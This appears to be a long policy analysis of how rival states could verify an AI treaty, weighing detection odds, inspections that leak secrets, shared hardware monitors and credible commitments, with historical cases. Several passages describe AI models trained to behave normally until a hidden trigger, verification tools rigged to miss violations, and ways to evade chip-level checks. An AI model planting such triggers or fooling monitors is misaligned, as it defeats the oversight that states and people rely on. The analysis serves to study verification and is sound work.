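A treaty restrains a government only if the other side is likely enough to catch it cheating. Suppose the government gains *g* from a violation that goes undetected and loses *l*, through retaliation or the end of the treaty, if the other side detects it. If the chance of detection is *d*, its expected gain from cheating is (1 − *d*)*g* − *dl*, which is positive when *d* is below *g*/(*g* + *l*). With *g* = 1 and *l* = 4, the threshold is 0.2.

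Now suppose the Leader's tools detect 60 percent of violations and the Laggard's detect 10 percent. A Laggard that cheated would expect 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 4 = −2, while a Leader that cheated would expect 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5. The treaty would therefore deter only the Laggard from cheating, even though its terms are the same for both. Nobody has measured how well either side could police an AI treaty, so these figures are only illustrative.

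Even if the Leader intends to comply, the Laggard cannot confirm this and may refuse to sign. That would hurt the Leader too, since a lasting treaty was worth 12 units to it in the earlier comparison of long and short treaties. The Leader therefore has a good reason to make itself easier to check.

A Laggard could do a little about this without better tools. It could threaten a larger penalty, but at 10 percent detection the penalty would have to be nine times the gain from cheating, and a weaker state may be unable to inflict that. It could agree to limit only things that are worth little to a cheat, here less than about 0.44. Or it could look several times. Three independent looks, each with a 10 percent chance of detecting a violation, would catch it 27 percent of the time, which is enough to deter. Repeated looks help against violations that take years, such as building a fleet, but not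 against quick ones, such as copying a file.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Each side could open its sites to the other, but states often refuse to do this, and *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons also learns things that would help in attacking the base. Access has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use what it has learned than keep the treaty. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions, so the states don't reach a treaty.

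In their model, a lot depends on how quickly a cheat could succeed. The example below uses invented numbers and no discounting. Two states have 100 units to divide, one a month. Without inspections, war is worth 55 units to the inspecting state and 35 to the inspected state, so a treaty saves 10. A secret attempt to arm lowers the inspected state's payoff by 1 unit, and success would raise its war payoff to 60. Suppose each attempt has a 20 percent chance of success.

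- **Enough transparency.** Cheating offers the inspected state 0.2 × 25 − 1 = 4. It also puts at risk the 10 units that the treaty saves, which are the most the inspecting state can offer as a reward for complying. The inspected state loses this reward if the attempt succeeds and so becomes known, or if it fails and inspectors notice. If inspectors notice a share *τ* of failed attempts, the expected loss is (0.2 + 0.8*τ*) × 10, so *τ* has to be at least 0.25.
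- **Enough security.** The inspected state could also expel the inspectors and arm openly, which is worth 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 35 − 1 = 39. The inspecting state could attack, which is worth 55 plus whatever the inspections have added. With 1 unit for the current month, these claims come to 95, so the inspections can add at most 5 units. That is five percentage points on the inspecting state's chance of winning.

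If each attempt instead has a 40 percent chance of success, inspectors have to catch 83 percent of failed attempts. The claims already add up to 100, so the treaty can work only if inspections don't help the inspecting state in war at all. A technology that lets cheats succeed twice as fast can therefore rule out a treaty that would otherwise have worked.

Coe and Vaynman find this pattern between the world wars. The naval treaties needed no inspectors because a battleship takes years to build, usually in the open, and spies could count the hulls. Governments accepted that small excesses in tonnage would go undetected, though Japan's overweight cruisers suggest that they accepted too much. Aircraft were different because a factory making commercial planes could soon make bombers. France wanted inspections before it would limit air and land forces. Britain refused, partly because inspectors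 would have discovered how small its stocks were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

The best precedent for a solution is the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles. The missiles' mobile launchers could move at night and escape satellites. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections of almost any missile site at any time. It later concluded it could not accept its own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. In the second round, the Americans asked for access to a single Soviet production plant and devised a sensor for it. The sensor showed whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of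 other missiles made there. Both sides knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but they judged the chance of detection high enough.

This evidence is strong for the missile treaty, where it includes memoirs and Politburo accounts in which Soviet leaders decided that their military's objections had more to do with hiding incompetence than with protecting secrets. It is weaker as an account of arms control generally. The arms races in Coe and Vaynman's cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the cases are important, but this does not show how often fear of inspectors was decisive. Other scholars blame domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block treaties only because each side refuses monitoring that would satisfy the other side's hawks. That is plausible, though some hawks would probably object to any treaty.

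### Why AI is harder to inspect than uranium

Nuclear inspections worked because nuclear material sits in a few specialised places. Vaynman and Volpe, in their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, point out that an inspector in a power plant learns little about the host's conventional forces. AI is not confined in this way. Checking a general-purpose model would probably mean disclosing its algorithms, training data and uses, from which a rival could learn a great deal about both the economy and the armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that the harm from this transparency will always exceed the benefit, and they call proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, fundamentally flawed.

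They also expect AI to speed up cheating. Militaries could adapt a civilian drone network to new tasks in hours, while older conversions took months. In the model above, faster cheating made a treaty impossible. As an alternative, they propose the agreed markers for military AI mentioned earlier, which could include a digital watermark in every system. They cite rockets as a precedent. By the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union had put their long-range missiles in hardened silos, while space rockets stayed above ground, so anyone could tell them apart. But each country put its missiles underground for its own protection. A watermark wouldn't protect an AI system, so a state that meant to cheat would leave it off.

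Vaynman and Volpe accept that cheating is a serious problem. They think their scheme would work only if any secret advantage were small and brief, and if the rules did not expose companies' private information. A two-year lead in tools might be too long by that standard, at least if the tools helped in war.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that draws on 18 interviews with experts, offers a more hopeful view. It sets small systems aside and examines how states could check work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months. Someone would have to confirm that each side had described its declared computing accurately and had no undeclared computing elsewhere. Baker, Kulp and colleagues found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, though engineers have not yet built or tested many of the technologies involved.

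The two views conflict less than they seem to because they concern different rules. To verify a rule about how armies use AI, inspectors would have to look inside military systems, a case Vaynman and Volpe think is hopeless. A rule about the largest training runs involves buildings, electricity and rare chips, so in the treaty case the limit on computing centres is the easier half to verify. Neither approach would help verify a limit on bargaining tools, which are too easy to hide.

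### What a borrowed inspector could do

The Leader could offer its verification tool to the Laggards, which would raise their chance of detecting a violation from 10 percent to 60 percent. In principle, the treaty would then bind both sides, but a Laggard would have three fears about accepting the tool.

The tool might miss the Leader's violations or falsely report violations by the Laggard. Developers can train an AI model to behave normally until it encounters a particular trigger and then act differently. Auditors in 2025 and 2026 found some of these planted behaviours, most reliably when they could examine a model's training data or internal workings, but nobody can yet prove that a model has none.

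A tool that may be rigged is worse for the Laggard than one that is merely inaccurate. Suppose the Laggard thinks there is an even chance that the Leader has rigged the tool to ignore the Leader's violations. The Leader knows whether it did, so if the tool is rigged, it can cheat without fear. This is true even though the Laggard would expect the tool to catch 30 percent of violations on average, which is above the threshold. Whether the Laggard should sign depends on how much it would lose by being wrong. If it would gain 8 from an honest treaty and lose 12 from a secretly broken one, it should sign only if it thinks the chance of rigging is below 40 percent.

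If a state that complies still faces a chance *f* of being falsely accused and punished, the treaty deters cheating only when (*d* − *f*)*l* is at least (1 − *d*)*g*. With the original numbers, a treaty whose tool detects 60 percent of violations still deters cheating at a false-alarm rate of up to 50 percent, but if the tool detects only 25 percent, the limit is about 6 percent. If the Leader can produce an accusation whenever it likes, the Laggard has no reason to comply, because it may be punished anyway.

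The tool might also spy by sending home more data than the treaty allows. The classic example is the Swiss firm Crypto AG, which sold cipher machines to governments around the world. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned the firm, and its rigged machines let both agencies read customers' messages. The public learned the full story only in 2020. The Soviet Union and China never became customers. Rivals with good intelligence services thus protected themselves, while the machines exposed poorer states, which most needed to buy their security from others. A Laggard in that position today would also be the most likely to accept a free verification tool.

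States have spied through human inspectors as well as through machines. After the Gulf War of 1991, a UN commission searched Iraq for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman, relying largely on the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, report that the CIA penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Spying was hard to avoid at some of the disputed sites. Saddam Hussein's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Captured tapes record him and his officials discussing the danger that inspections posed to the regime, and Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at sites of this kind.

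Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to revive them once sanctions ended. Senior American officials read its obstruction as proof that it was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman think that without the fear of espionage, Iraq would have accepted even the most intrusive inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. The claim about inspections is well supported. The claim about the war assumes that Washington wanted only to end the weapons programmes, but some American officials also wanted to remove Saddam. Still, Coe and Vaynman have a fair point against Debs and Monteiro, who used the same war to show how secrecy causes conflict and thought inspections could never prove that Iraq had nothing. A large enough team could have watched every possible site, but Washington could not convincingly promise to use the team only for that purpose. In this case, then,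 the secrecy came from a commitment problem.

Finally, the Leader might switch the tool off just before cheating, or in a crisis, when the Laggard most needs it. The danger is greater if the tool also controls the chips it monitors. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for China to comply with American export limits. The complaint mentioned location tracking and remote shutdown. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches, and no public evidence of either has emerged. Beijing also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, so the complaint may have been partly industrial policy. But American legislators were openly proposing to track exported chips, and a Laggard can refuse a product without proof of a backdoor.

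### What warhead inspectors learned

Arms controllers have worked on a version of this problem since the 1990s. Suppose a country promises to dismantle nuclear warheads and presents a sealed container, and an inspector wants to check that it holds a real warhead. She could use a radiation detector, but the detailed reading would also reveal design secrets. Engineers therefore put the detector behind an information barrier, a device that analyses the reading and shows only a green or a red light.

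In a warhead inspection, the host fears that a device supplied by the inspector secretly records the measurements, while the inspector fears that a device supplied by the host will show a pass whatever it measures. The host also will not let a device leave the site once it has been near a warhead, so the inspector cannot take it home to examine it, and she cannot trust a device that has been left overnight with the host.

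One partial solution is to build ten identical devices and choose one at random for the measurement. The inspector takes the other nine home and pulls them apart. If the inspector can recognise the trick, a host that rigged one device would have a 90 percent chance of getting caught, and a host that rigged all ten would certainly get caught. Britain and Norway built an information barrier together in a project that began in 2007, which showed that a nuclear and a non-nuclear state could cooperate on one. No treaty has yet relied on such a device to confirm that a warhead is real.

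An AI inspector is even harder to check than a radiation detector, which does one thing and has simple circuits. A model with billions of parameters may have thousands of abilities that nobody intended, and examining its parts does not show what it will do.

### Building the inspector together

Baker and colleagues recommend that all parties use the same design for any monitoring device, keep it as simple as possible, publish it, and perhaps develop it jointly. The inspected state could then scan the devices, take apart a random sample, and oversee their manufacture. The inspecting state would vet them in the same way and seal them in enclosures that reveal tampering.

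Building a verification device together addresses both spying and false reports, because each side sees everything that goes into it. But this works best between equals, because a Leader that is years ahead could hide something in the shared design that the Laggard's engineers would not recognise. The Leader may also hesitate, because its partners would learn how to build such tools. Baker and colleagues describe the precautions this requires as challenging even for simple sensors, and an AI model that both sides trained together would need far more vetting.

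The random selection used for warhead detectors also works well for hardware. Suppose a state installs 1,000 monitoring devices and rigs 10. If the other side takes apart 100 at random, it has about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one rigged device. If it takes apart 300, the chance is about 97 percent. Inspectors could also check a training run by rerunning random segments on their own machines and comparing the results. Baker and colleagues warn that a state might fake results it had never computed, so inspectors would need further tests that nobody has yet perfected.

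Choosing at random between copies of a program does little to protect against a flaw that is in every copy. Giving each side its own copy doesn't help either if the Leader planted the flaw before the copies were made.

A Laggard that held its own copy, on machines with no outside connection, would at least not have to worry that the Leader might later switch that copy off or alter it. The two sides could also run their copies on the same evidence and compare the answers. Baker and colleagues note that AI systems often give slightly different outputs when they process the same input twice, so engineers would have to remove this variation before a difference could count as a sign of tampering. A bigger obstacle is that each copy needs to see the evidence, so a copy held by the Laggard would have access to the Leader's secrets.

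Baker and colleagues suggest "trusted clusters", small computing centres that the two sides secure together. The inspecting state would supply and operate the computers, so it could trust the results. The inspected state would control the building and everything that left it, so it could ensure that only the agreed answers came out. A thousand yes-or-no answers amount to about 125 bytes, while the weights of a large AI model fill hundreds of gigabytes, so nobody could steal a model through the answers. But limiting the amount of information does not protect every kind of secret, because a single yes to whether a mobile launcher is in a particular valley is enough to target it.

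### Rival inspectors and simple ones

Rivals could each build their own verification processor instead of agreeing on one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a device for AI chips that contains a processor from each bloc. The processors run the same check, and the device could lock if their results differ, so each bloc can trust the device without trusting the other's processor. The part that compares the results still needs protection that everyone trusts, and the paper proposes putting it inside nested enclosures, each built by a different bloc. The design suits two blocs whose members trust one another, and it gets harder with each additional bloc.

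Using one processor from each bloc protects well against false reports, because a violation approved by a rigged processor would still have to get past the honest one. But if a disagreement locks the device, either bloc can shut down the other's chips by making its own processor disagree. It would be safer for a disagreement to trigger an investigation while the chips keep running. This would slow the response to a violation, but it would remove the kill switch that the Laggard fears.

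The design also assumes that both blocs can build a competent checker, which the Laggard by definition cannot yet do. If the Leader's system catches 60 percent of violations and the Laggard's catches 10 percent, the two will often disagree even when neither side is acting in bad faith. The arrangement would do little to correct the original imbalance, because the Laggard's weak system would still be the only independent check on the Leader. Two systems trained on similar data could also miss the same violations, so their agreement might be weaker evidence than it seemed.

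A much simpler tool may be better. Power meters on a computing centre, or a small published program with few parameters, leave little room for a hidden function, and a Laggard's own engineers can check them. The missile sensor of 1987 worked on the same principle. Such tools catch fewer violations, but the treaty in the opening example needs a detection rate of only 20 percent. A meter that both sides trust and that catches 25 percent of violations would make the treaty bind both sides, while a highly capable inspector that the Laggard distrusts would not. The meter's false alarm rate would have to stay below about 6 percent, which is demanding.

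Baker and colleagues expect simple tools that measure chips from the outside to be imprecise, so these tools suit rules under which a small amount of undeclared computing does not matter. As researchers learn to build strong AI with less computing, the amount a state could hide within the measurement error becomes more dangerous. A simple tool might therefore work for the first years of a treaty and then need replacing.

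### Secure hardware and mathematical proof

Some engineers hope to avoid trusting any inspector by building the checks into the chips. With a feature called secure boot, a chip will run only approved system software. With Confidential Computing, several parties can feed encrypted data to an agreed program, and the hardware returns a signed result without revealing the data to anyone. Chips could then issue certificates that identify the model behind a result, or the code and data used to train that model. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried Confidential Computing in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy tools, to run confidential safety tests.

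Rival states would test this hardware's security much harder than any pilot has. Baker and colleagues report that researchers on small budgets have repeatedly broken the security of leading companies' chips. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and a competitor's comparable technologies in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't repair flaws in finished hardware, and replacing 4 million top chips at 2023 prices would cost about $120 billion. A Laggard would also care who made the chip. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have all built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, but a Chinese government would be very unlikely to accept an American company's signature as proof that an American company had complied.

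Separate devices attached to the chips avoid the worst of this problem, because the inspecting state can get them from suppliers it trusts and technicians can add them to existing machines. Devices that read the traffic between chips would reveal the most, but the strongest versions require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around the chips. Power sensors are easier to add but reveal less. To keep errors small, a country might need one device for every chip, which could mean making and installing millions of them.

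Hardware can also enforce rules, which revives the Laggard's fear of an off switch. One proposal would make chips slow down unless they regularly received a licence confirming compliance. If the Leader issued the licences, it could cripple the Laggard's industry by withholding them. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any penalty. They also describe a milder version, in which the inspected state's own chips issue the licences and the other side only observes. The Laggard would keep control of its machines, and the Leader would know how many were running. Of the available designs, this seems the most acceptable to a weaker state, but the Leader would have to give up automatic enforcement.

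Cryptography offers a different way to show compliance while keeping secrets. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It could show, for example, that a model passed an agreed test without revealing the model. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) applies the method to audits of software that uses AI, and acknowledges that the auditor must still trust the cryptography, and trust that the proof refers to the system actually in use, instead of trusting the company. The framework also assumes that the programs on the computer producing the proof have not been tampered with. That may be reasonable for a commercial audit, but a treaty inspector could not assume it about a rival's computing centre. A proof about one model also gives no information about another model in an undeclared building.

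### A neutral builder

If neither side trusts the other's tool, a third party could build one and report only whether each side is complying. Coe and Vaynman note that in theory this eliminates the conflict between transparency and security. In practice, they say, a state may suspect that the third party is biased and will suppress evidence, or that its rival has penetrated the third party. That second suspicion proved correct for the UN inspectors in Iraq, and Crypto AG relied on Switzerland's reputation for neutrality.

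A further problem with AI is that few neutral countries could build a first-rate inspector. Most would probably start from a model made by a company in the Leader or a large Laggard, and would inherit whatever was hidden in it. A neutral body might be more useful for looking after things that others have made. It could store sealed devices, make the random choices, host the trusted cluster, and keep the reference copy of the software that both sides compare with their own. These jobs require honesty and careful record-keeping more than advanced engineering, and other parties can check them.

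Small laggards may have to depend on larger powers to detect violations. Baker and colleagues suggest that a third country that distrusted its own intelligence service could rely on the United States to catch China and on China to catch the United States, since each would have a strong reason to look. This works as long as the two are rivals, but it would fail if they quietly agreed to ignore each other's violations.

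### What could be ready during a two-year lead

None of the advanced designs is likely to be ready within the two years of the treaty case. Baker and colleagues think it will probably be possible to evade checks built into or attached to chips until engineers make substantial progress. The problems they list as unsolved include confirming that a finished chip matches its published design and detecting data that a state has invented to fool the checks. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, agree that many ideal solutions are not yet feasible, but argue that more access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often take their place. More access brings back the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, although a commercial data centre away from any military base would hold fewer secrets than one of Saddam's palaces.

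Methods that depend on people could start sooner. Baker and colleagues propose protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. Large AI projects typically involve hundreds of people, which makes secrets hard to keep. If 300 people knew about a violation and each had one chance in a thousand of reporting it in a given year, the chance of a report that year would be 26 percent, above the threshold of 0.2. If the government let only 30 people know, the chance would fall to 3 percent. Nobody knows how likely an employee is to speak up, and the likelihood surely differs between countries. It should be higher in a state with a free press and weaker control over its engineers. If the Leader is that kind of state, its openness would help the Laggards make up for their worse tools, while the Leader would rely on its technology to check them.

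Governments may settle for weak checks in any case. According to Vaynman's 2026 book on arms control between adversaries, agreements become possible when domestic change, such as a new leader or social unrest, makes a rival's behaviour uncertain. States that had relied on informal understandings hedge with lightly monitored agreements, while states that had expected deception take a calculated risk on intensive verification. A shrinking lead in AI tools also creates uncertainty, but of a technical kind she does not study. If the same pattern held, rivals as suspicious as the United States and China would want intensive checks, which nobody has ready.

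The Leader could still use its best tool without asking anyone to trust it. It could run the tool privately on its own satellite images and records to decide where to look, then request a visit under the treaty. Inspectors would use simple equipment that both sides had vetted to establish what was there. The IAEA has often worked this way, learning of violations from national intelligence agencies. A false lead would result in an unnecessary visit, not a finding that the Laggard had broken the treaty. The Laggards would need the same right to request visits to the Leader's sites, and perhaps more visits, because without a good tool they would waste more of them.

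## Can the leader tie its own hands through institutions?

Inspections can show a Laggard whether the Leader is keeping its promises now, but not whether it will keep them next year, when it may be stronger or have a different government. Strategic restraint is meant to remove this doubt by making the Leader worse off if it breaks the limits it has accepted on its later conduct.

### Ikenberry's bargain

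The best-known account is *After Victory* (2001), in which the political scientist G. John Ikenberry compares the settlements after the wars that ended in 1815, 1919 and 1945, and after the Cold War. A state that has just won a major war has more power than it is likely to have later. It can dominate weaker states, withdraw, or found institutions. If it founds institutions, it gives up some immediate gains in exchange for rules that suit it and may outlast its advantage. Weaker states join because the institutions limit the winner and give them a say, which eases their fear that it will dominate or abandon them.

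Even a Leader that is ahead only in advice could benefit from the trade. In the earlier 100-month example, better advisers were worth 0.02 units a month, or 0.48 over a 24-month lead. A Leader that took only 0.005 a month for all 100 months would get 0.5. It could therefore give up three-quarters of its monthly gain and still come out slightly ahead, provided the Laggard kept to the terms after catching up.

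Ikenberry gives two main reasons why weaker states might believe in the limits. Institutions become harder to leave as governments, companies and armies plan around them. Democracies also make more credible promises, because they argue in the open, foreign governments can lobby inside them, and one leader cannot quickly change their policy alone. He finds that restraint went furthest after 1945, when the United States built NATO and a new monetary system with other democracies. But the checks on a democratic leader also make it hard for a democracy to commit in the first place. President Wilson designed the League of Nations in 1919, and the Senate then refused to let the United States join.

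### The realist reply

Realists, who explain world politics mainly by the distribution of power, doubt that institutions restrain the states that created them. In *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994), John Mearsheimer argued that institutions mostly reflect the interests of the strongest states and have little effect of their own. Randall Schweller, reviewing *After Victory* in 2001, objected that weak states cannot enforce rules against a dominant one, and that the Soviet threat explains much of the cooperation Ikenberry credits to institutions. Lloyd Gruber's *Ruling the World* (2000) argues that weaker states may join only because the strong will go ahead without them and staying out would leave them worse off. If so, their joining is not evidence that they believed the limits on the strong would hold.

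Realists can point to several cases in which the United States abandoned its institutional commitments. In 1971 President Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold, the basis of the postwar monetary system, without consulting his allies. In 2002 the United States left the 1972 treaty on missile defences after giving six months' notice. It has twice left and rejoined UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, and in 2025 it announced that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

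Ikenberry argues that institutions give a strong state more to lose by leaving, and that this potential loss can grow with time. He does not claim that they make leaving impossible. NATO survived the Soviet collapse, although several realists had expected it to fade once it had no enemy. In *Liberal Leviathan* (2011), he treats the Bush administration's attempt to act outside the rules as a damaging failure.

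The two sides agree on more than it seems, since both can accept that a state leaves an institution when it would gain more than it would lose. The United States loses little by leaving UNESCO, but it would lose bases and allies by leaving NATO. The harder problem for AI is that Ikenberry's best cases involve friendly states. The Soviet Union never joined the monetary system or NATO, and the Laggard that most needs reassurance today is a rival.

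### Which promises would a rival believe?

Patell and Guest give the fullest treatment of this question for AI. They imagine that the United States is about to gain overwhelming power and wants to convince its rivals that it won't use that power to threaten their survival. Mueller lists such reassurance as one of three ways to avert an attack.

In Patell and Guest's model, the Leader is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival cannot tell which. Suppose each side would lose 3 in an early war. If the rival waits and the Leader is aggressive, the Leader gains 8 and the rival loses 10. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from the model. With no further information, the rival attacks if it thinks the chance of an aggressive Leader is above 30 percent. The Leader can try to reassure it by accepting one of four kinds of cost.

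- **Sunk costs** are paid now, whatever happens later. A restrained Leader would pay up to 3, because that is all it saves by avoiding war. An aggressive Leader would pay up to 11, because it also gets to exploit its power. Any payment that a restrained Leader is willing to make, an aggressive one would make too, so the rival learns nothing.
- **Installment costs** fall due later, also whatever happens, like the upkeep of a foreign base. They fail for the same reason.
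- **Tied hands** cost nothing unless the Leader breaks its promise. A public pledge works this way if voters or other governments would punish a breach. If the punishment is at least 8, even an aggressive Leader gains nothing by breaking its word, so the rival need not know which kind it faces.
- **Reducible costs** are recoverable deposits. The Leader hands over something valuable and gets it back if it keeps its promise. The deposit also has to be worth at least 8.

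Tied hands and deposits usually make the Leader's intentions irrelevant without revealing them. There is one exception when a lead is temporary: an aggressive Leader might rather fight early than let its lead lapse unused. With a penalty of 11 or more, such a Leader would refuse the pledge, so a rival could learn something about a Leader's intentions from whether it was willing to sign.

### When power and leaders change

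A penalty that looks large today may look small after AI has transformed the economy. A deposit worth a tenth of the Leader's annual output would be worth only a hundredth if output grew tenfold. Public opinion is also a weak restraint. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment that concluded that fear of public punishment can make assurances credible, but they doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gained from it. Other governments could do little to a state that no longer needed them.

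The people in charge can also change. In the model, an aggressive government might replace a restrained one before the moment of decision. The rival should hold off from war only if the chance of this is no more than the rival's cost of war divided by its loss from exploitation, a ratio of 30 percent here. This limit matters only if the new government would gain more from dominance than it would lose from the penalty.

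A short lead eases both problems. Patell and Guest point out that a rival who expects to catch up needs reassurance only until the strategic situation changes. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year that a government willing to accept the penalty takes power. The chance is 19 percent over two years, which the rival in the example could tolerate, but 34 percent over four years, which it could not. The Leader's commitment is also easier to make, because a two-year promise is easier to get through a legislature than a permanent one.

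### Deposits and foreclosure guarantees

Patell and Guest suggest that the Leader could place money or computing power with a third party. With money, the timing of repayment matters, because an aggressive Leader could wait to be repaid and then strike. Their most practical idea is to house many of the Leader's AI chips in a country it does not control. The Leader could still use them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the Leader broke its promise. The Leader might try to take the chips back by force, but it would then have to strike the host and its rival at the same time. The deposit could also have an end date, set well after the Leader reaches an agreed level of AI, to give the rivals time to negotiate or catch up.

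In the model, the Leader also loses its deposit if the rival attacks first, a term few governments would accept. It would be hard to win domestic support for any deposit large enough to matter, and the paper describes the idea as far outside normal policy.

A foreclosure guarantee makes the forbidden action impossible instead of only discouraging it. The Leader might ensure that its AI systems cannot design certain weapons, or that they refuse such requests even from their owner. But developers cannot yet make AI refuse reliably, and the Leader could use its AI to design a successor without the restriction. The rival would also find even an honest guarantee very hard to verify. A related proposal is a weapon that can fire only after an attack, but each side would want a trigger that it secretly knew how to fool. A weapon that switches itself off in certain places would be easier to agree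 on, since it only has to detect its location.

They also consider automatic penalties. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included one, under which United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025. The clause shows that states can write a penalty that the accused state's friends cannot veto, but in this case the penalty fell on the weaker party, and no comparable clause has been used against the United States.

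More conventional steps include requiring congressional approval before a first strike. The wording would matter, because an earlier bill covered only combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week, and an AI-enabled attack might meet neither condition. Patell and Guest think no single measure would be enough, though several together might be.

### Does a lead in advice ask for less?

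A Leader that is ahead only in negotiating advice has much less to give up than one with a military lead. Suppose the Leader in the 100-month model pledges that its terms won't outlast its lead. If the lead brings only better advice, breaking the pledge is worth 1.52 units, the same as locking in the gain was worth earlier. If the lead instead raises the Leader's chance of winning a war from 0.5 to 0.7, fixing peak terms would give it 0.7 a month instead of 0.5, a gain of 15.2 units over the 76 months after the lead ends. The deposit or penalty has to be ten times larger in the second case, and larger still against the kind of dominance that Patell and Guest analyse.

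Ordinary reputation should also work better. A state with better advisers still needs trading partners, allies and signatories for its next treaty, so other governments can still punish it for breaking its word. The Laggard can accept a weaker assurance because its survival is not at stake.

But a promise not to use the best advisers is hard to police, as are limits on AI during talks, so the Leader would do better to bind itself in the text of the treaty. It could accept a review once the lead has closed, or a rule that no amendment passes without the Laggards' consent. The Laggards would then have to trust only clauses they can read, although they would still need competent advisers to understand them.

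The easier task is available only if the Laggards do not suspect that the same system also plans wars.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, President Truman's appointee Bernard Baruch presented a plan for American restraint to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, starting with uranium mines, and would carry out inspections. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of violators. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had, and hand over its atomic knowledge.

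Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the ban taking effect, and they would work out controls separately. Moscow also insisted on keeping its veto. In December the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The proposal then stalled in the Security Council.

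Each order required one side to trust the other when that side was most vulnerable. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would open its mines and factories and give up its own programme while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. In Patell and Guest's terms, the Americans promised to pay later and deposited nothing they would forfeit by stalling. The United States did not help its case when it tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific that July, or when Congress passed a law in August that restricted the sharing of atomic secrets even with Britain, its wartime partner.

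A better sequence might not have saved the plan. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and *Stalin and the Bomb* (Holloway, 1994) gives little reason to think he would have stopped it in return for an American promise. The Soviet Union expected to catch up, so it only had to wait, and it caught up in three years.

The United States could have placed bombs as a deposit in neutral custody at the start, but it would still have known how to build more. Likewise, a Leader in AI can lock away its chips and models, but its engineers keep their knowledge.

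### INTELSAT

In the early 1960s the United States was well ahead in communications satellites. In 1962 Congress created a private company, Comsat, to build a global system, and in August 1964 the United States and a group of mostly Western countries agreed to own it jointly through an organisation that became INTELSAT. Comsat started with 61 percent of the shares and managed the system. Later entrants could take at most 17 percent in total, and their shares would reduce every founder's share in proportion. The American share therefore could not fall below about 50.6 percent.

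The Europeans accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. The 1964 agreement provided for negotiations on a permanent replacement within a few years, by which time European industry expected to be stronger. The permanent agreements took effect in 1973. They tied each member's share to its use of the system, capped any member's vote on the board at 40 percent, and phased out Comsat's role as manager. As other countries sent more calls by satellite, the American share fell to about a quarter by the early 1980s.

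This comes close to the bargain Ikenberry describes. The United States gave up control it could have held for longer, and in return one system, using mostly American technology, became the world's standard. American companies built most of the early satellites. But the United States did not rely on restraint alone. When France and Germany wanted an American rocket to launch their own satellite, Symphonie, Washington agreed only on condition that they not use the satellite commercially. That condition helped persuade Europe to build its own rocket, Ariane.

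Several differences explain why this offer succeeded and Baruch's did not. The Laggards had something the Leader needed, because a satellite link across the Atlantic is useless without a ground station at the other end. Nobody had to disarm first, and every member could use the satellites while the shares were changing. Cheating was nearly impossible because shares and votes were on record. Perhaps most important, the members were allies dividing business profits, and none feared for its own survival. The Soviet Union stayed out and founded a rival organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971.

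INTELSAT is thus encouraging for a Leader that wants to reassure its friends about advice or inspection tools, but it is much weaker evidence about reassuring China. Its most useful feature for a treaty between rivals is the formula linking shares to use. The Leader's share fell automatically as the others' use grew, so it did not have to decide each year to be generous. A treaty on computing centres could similarly tie votes or limits to a measure that both sides can count, so that the Laggards' position would improve as they caught up.

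### What exists in late 2026

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the two countries would hold the new talks by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Before leaving for the November summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue there. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, he aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents.

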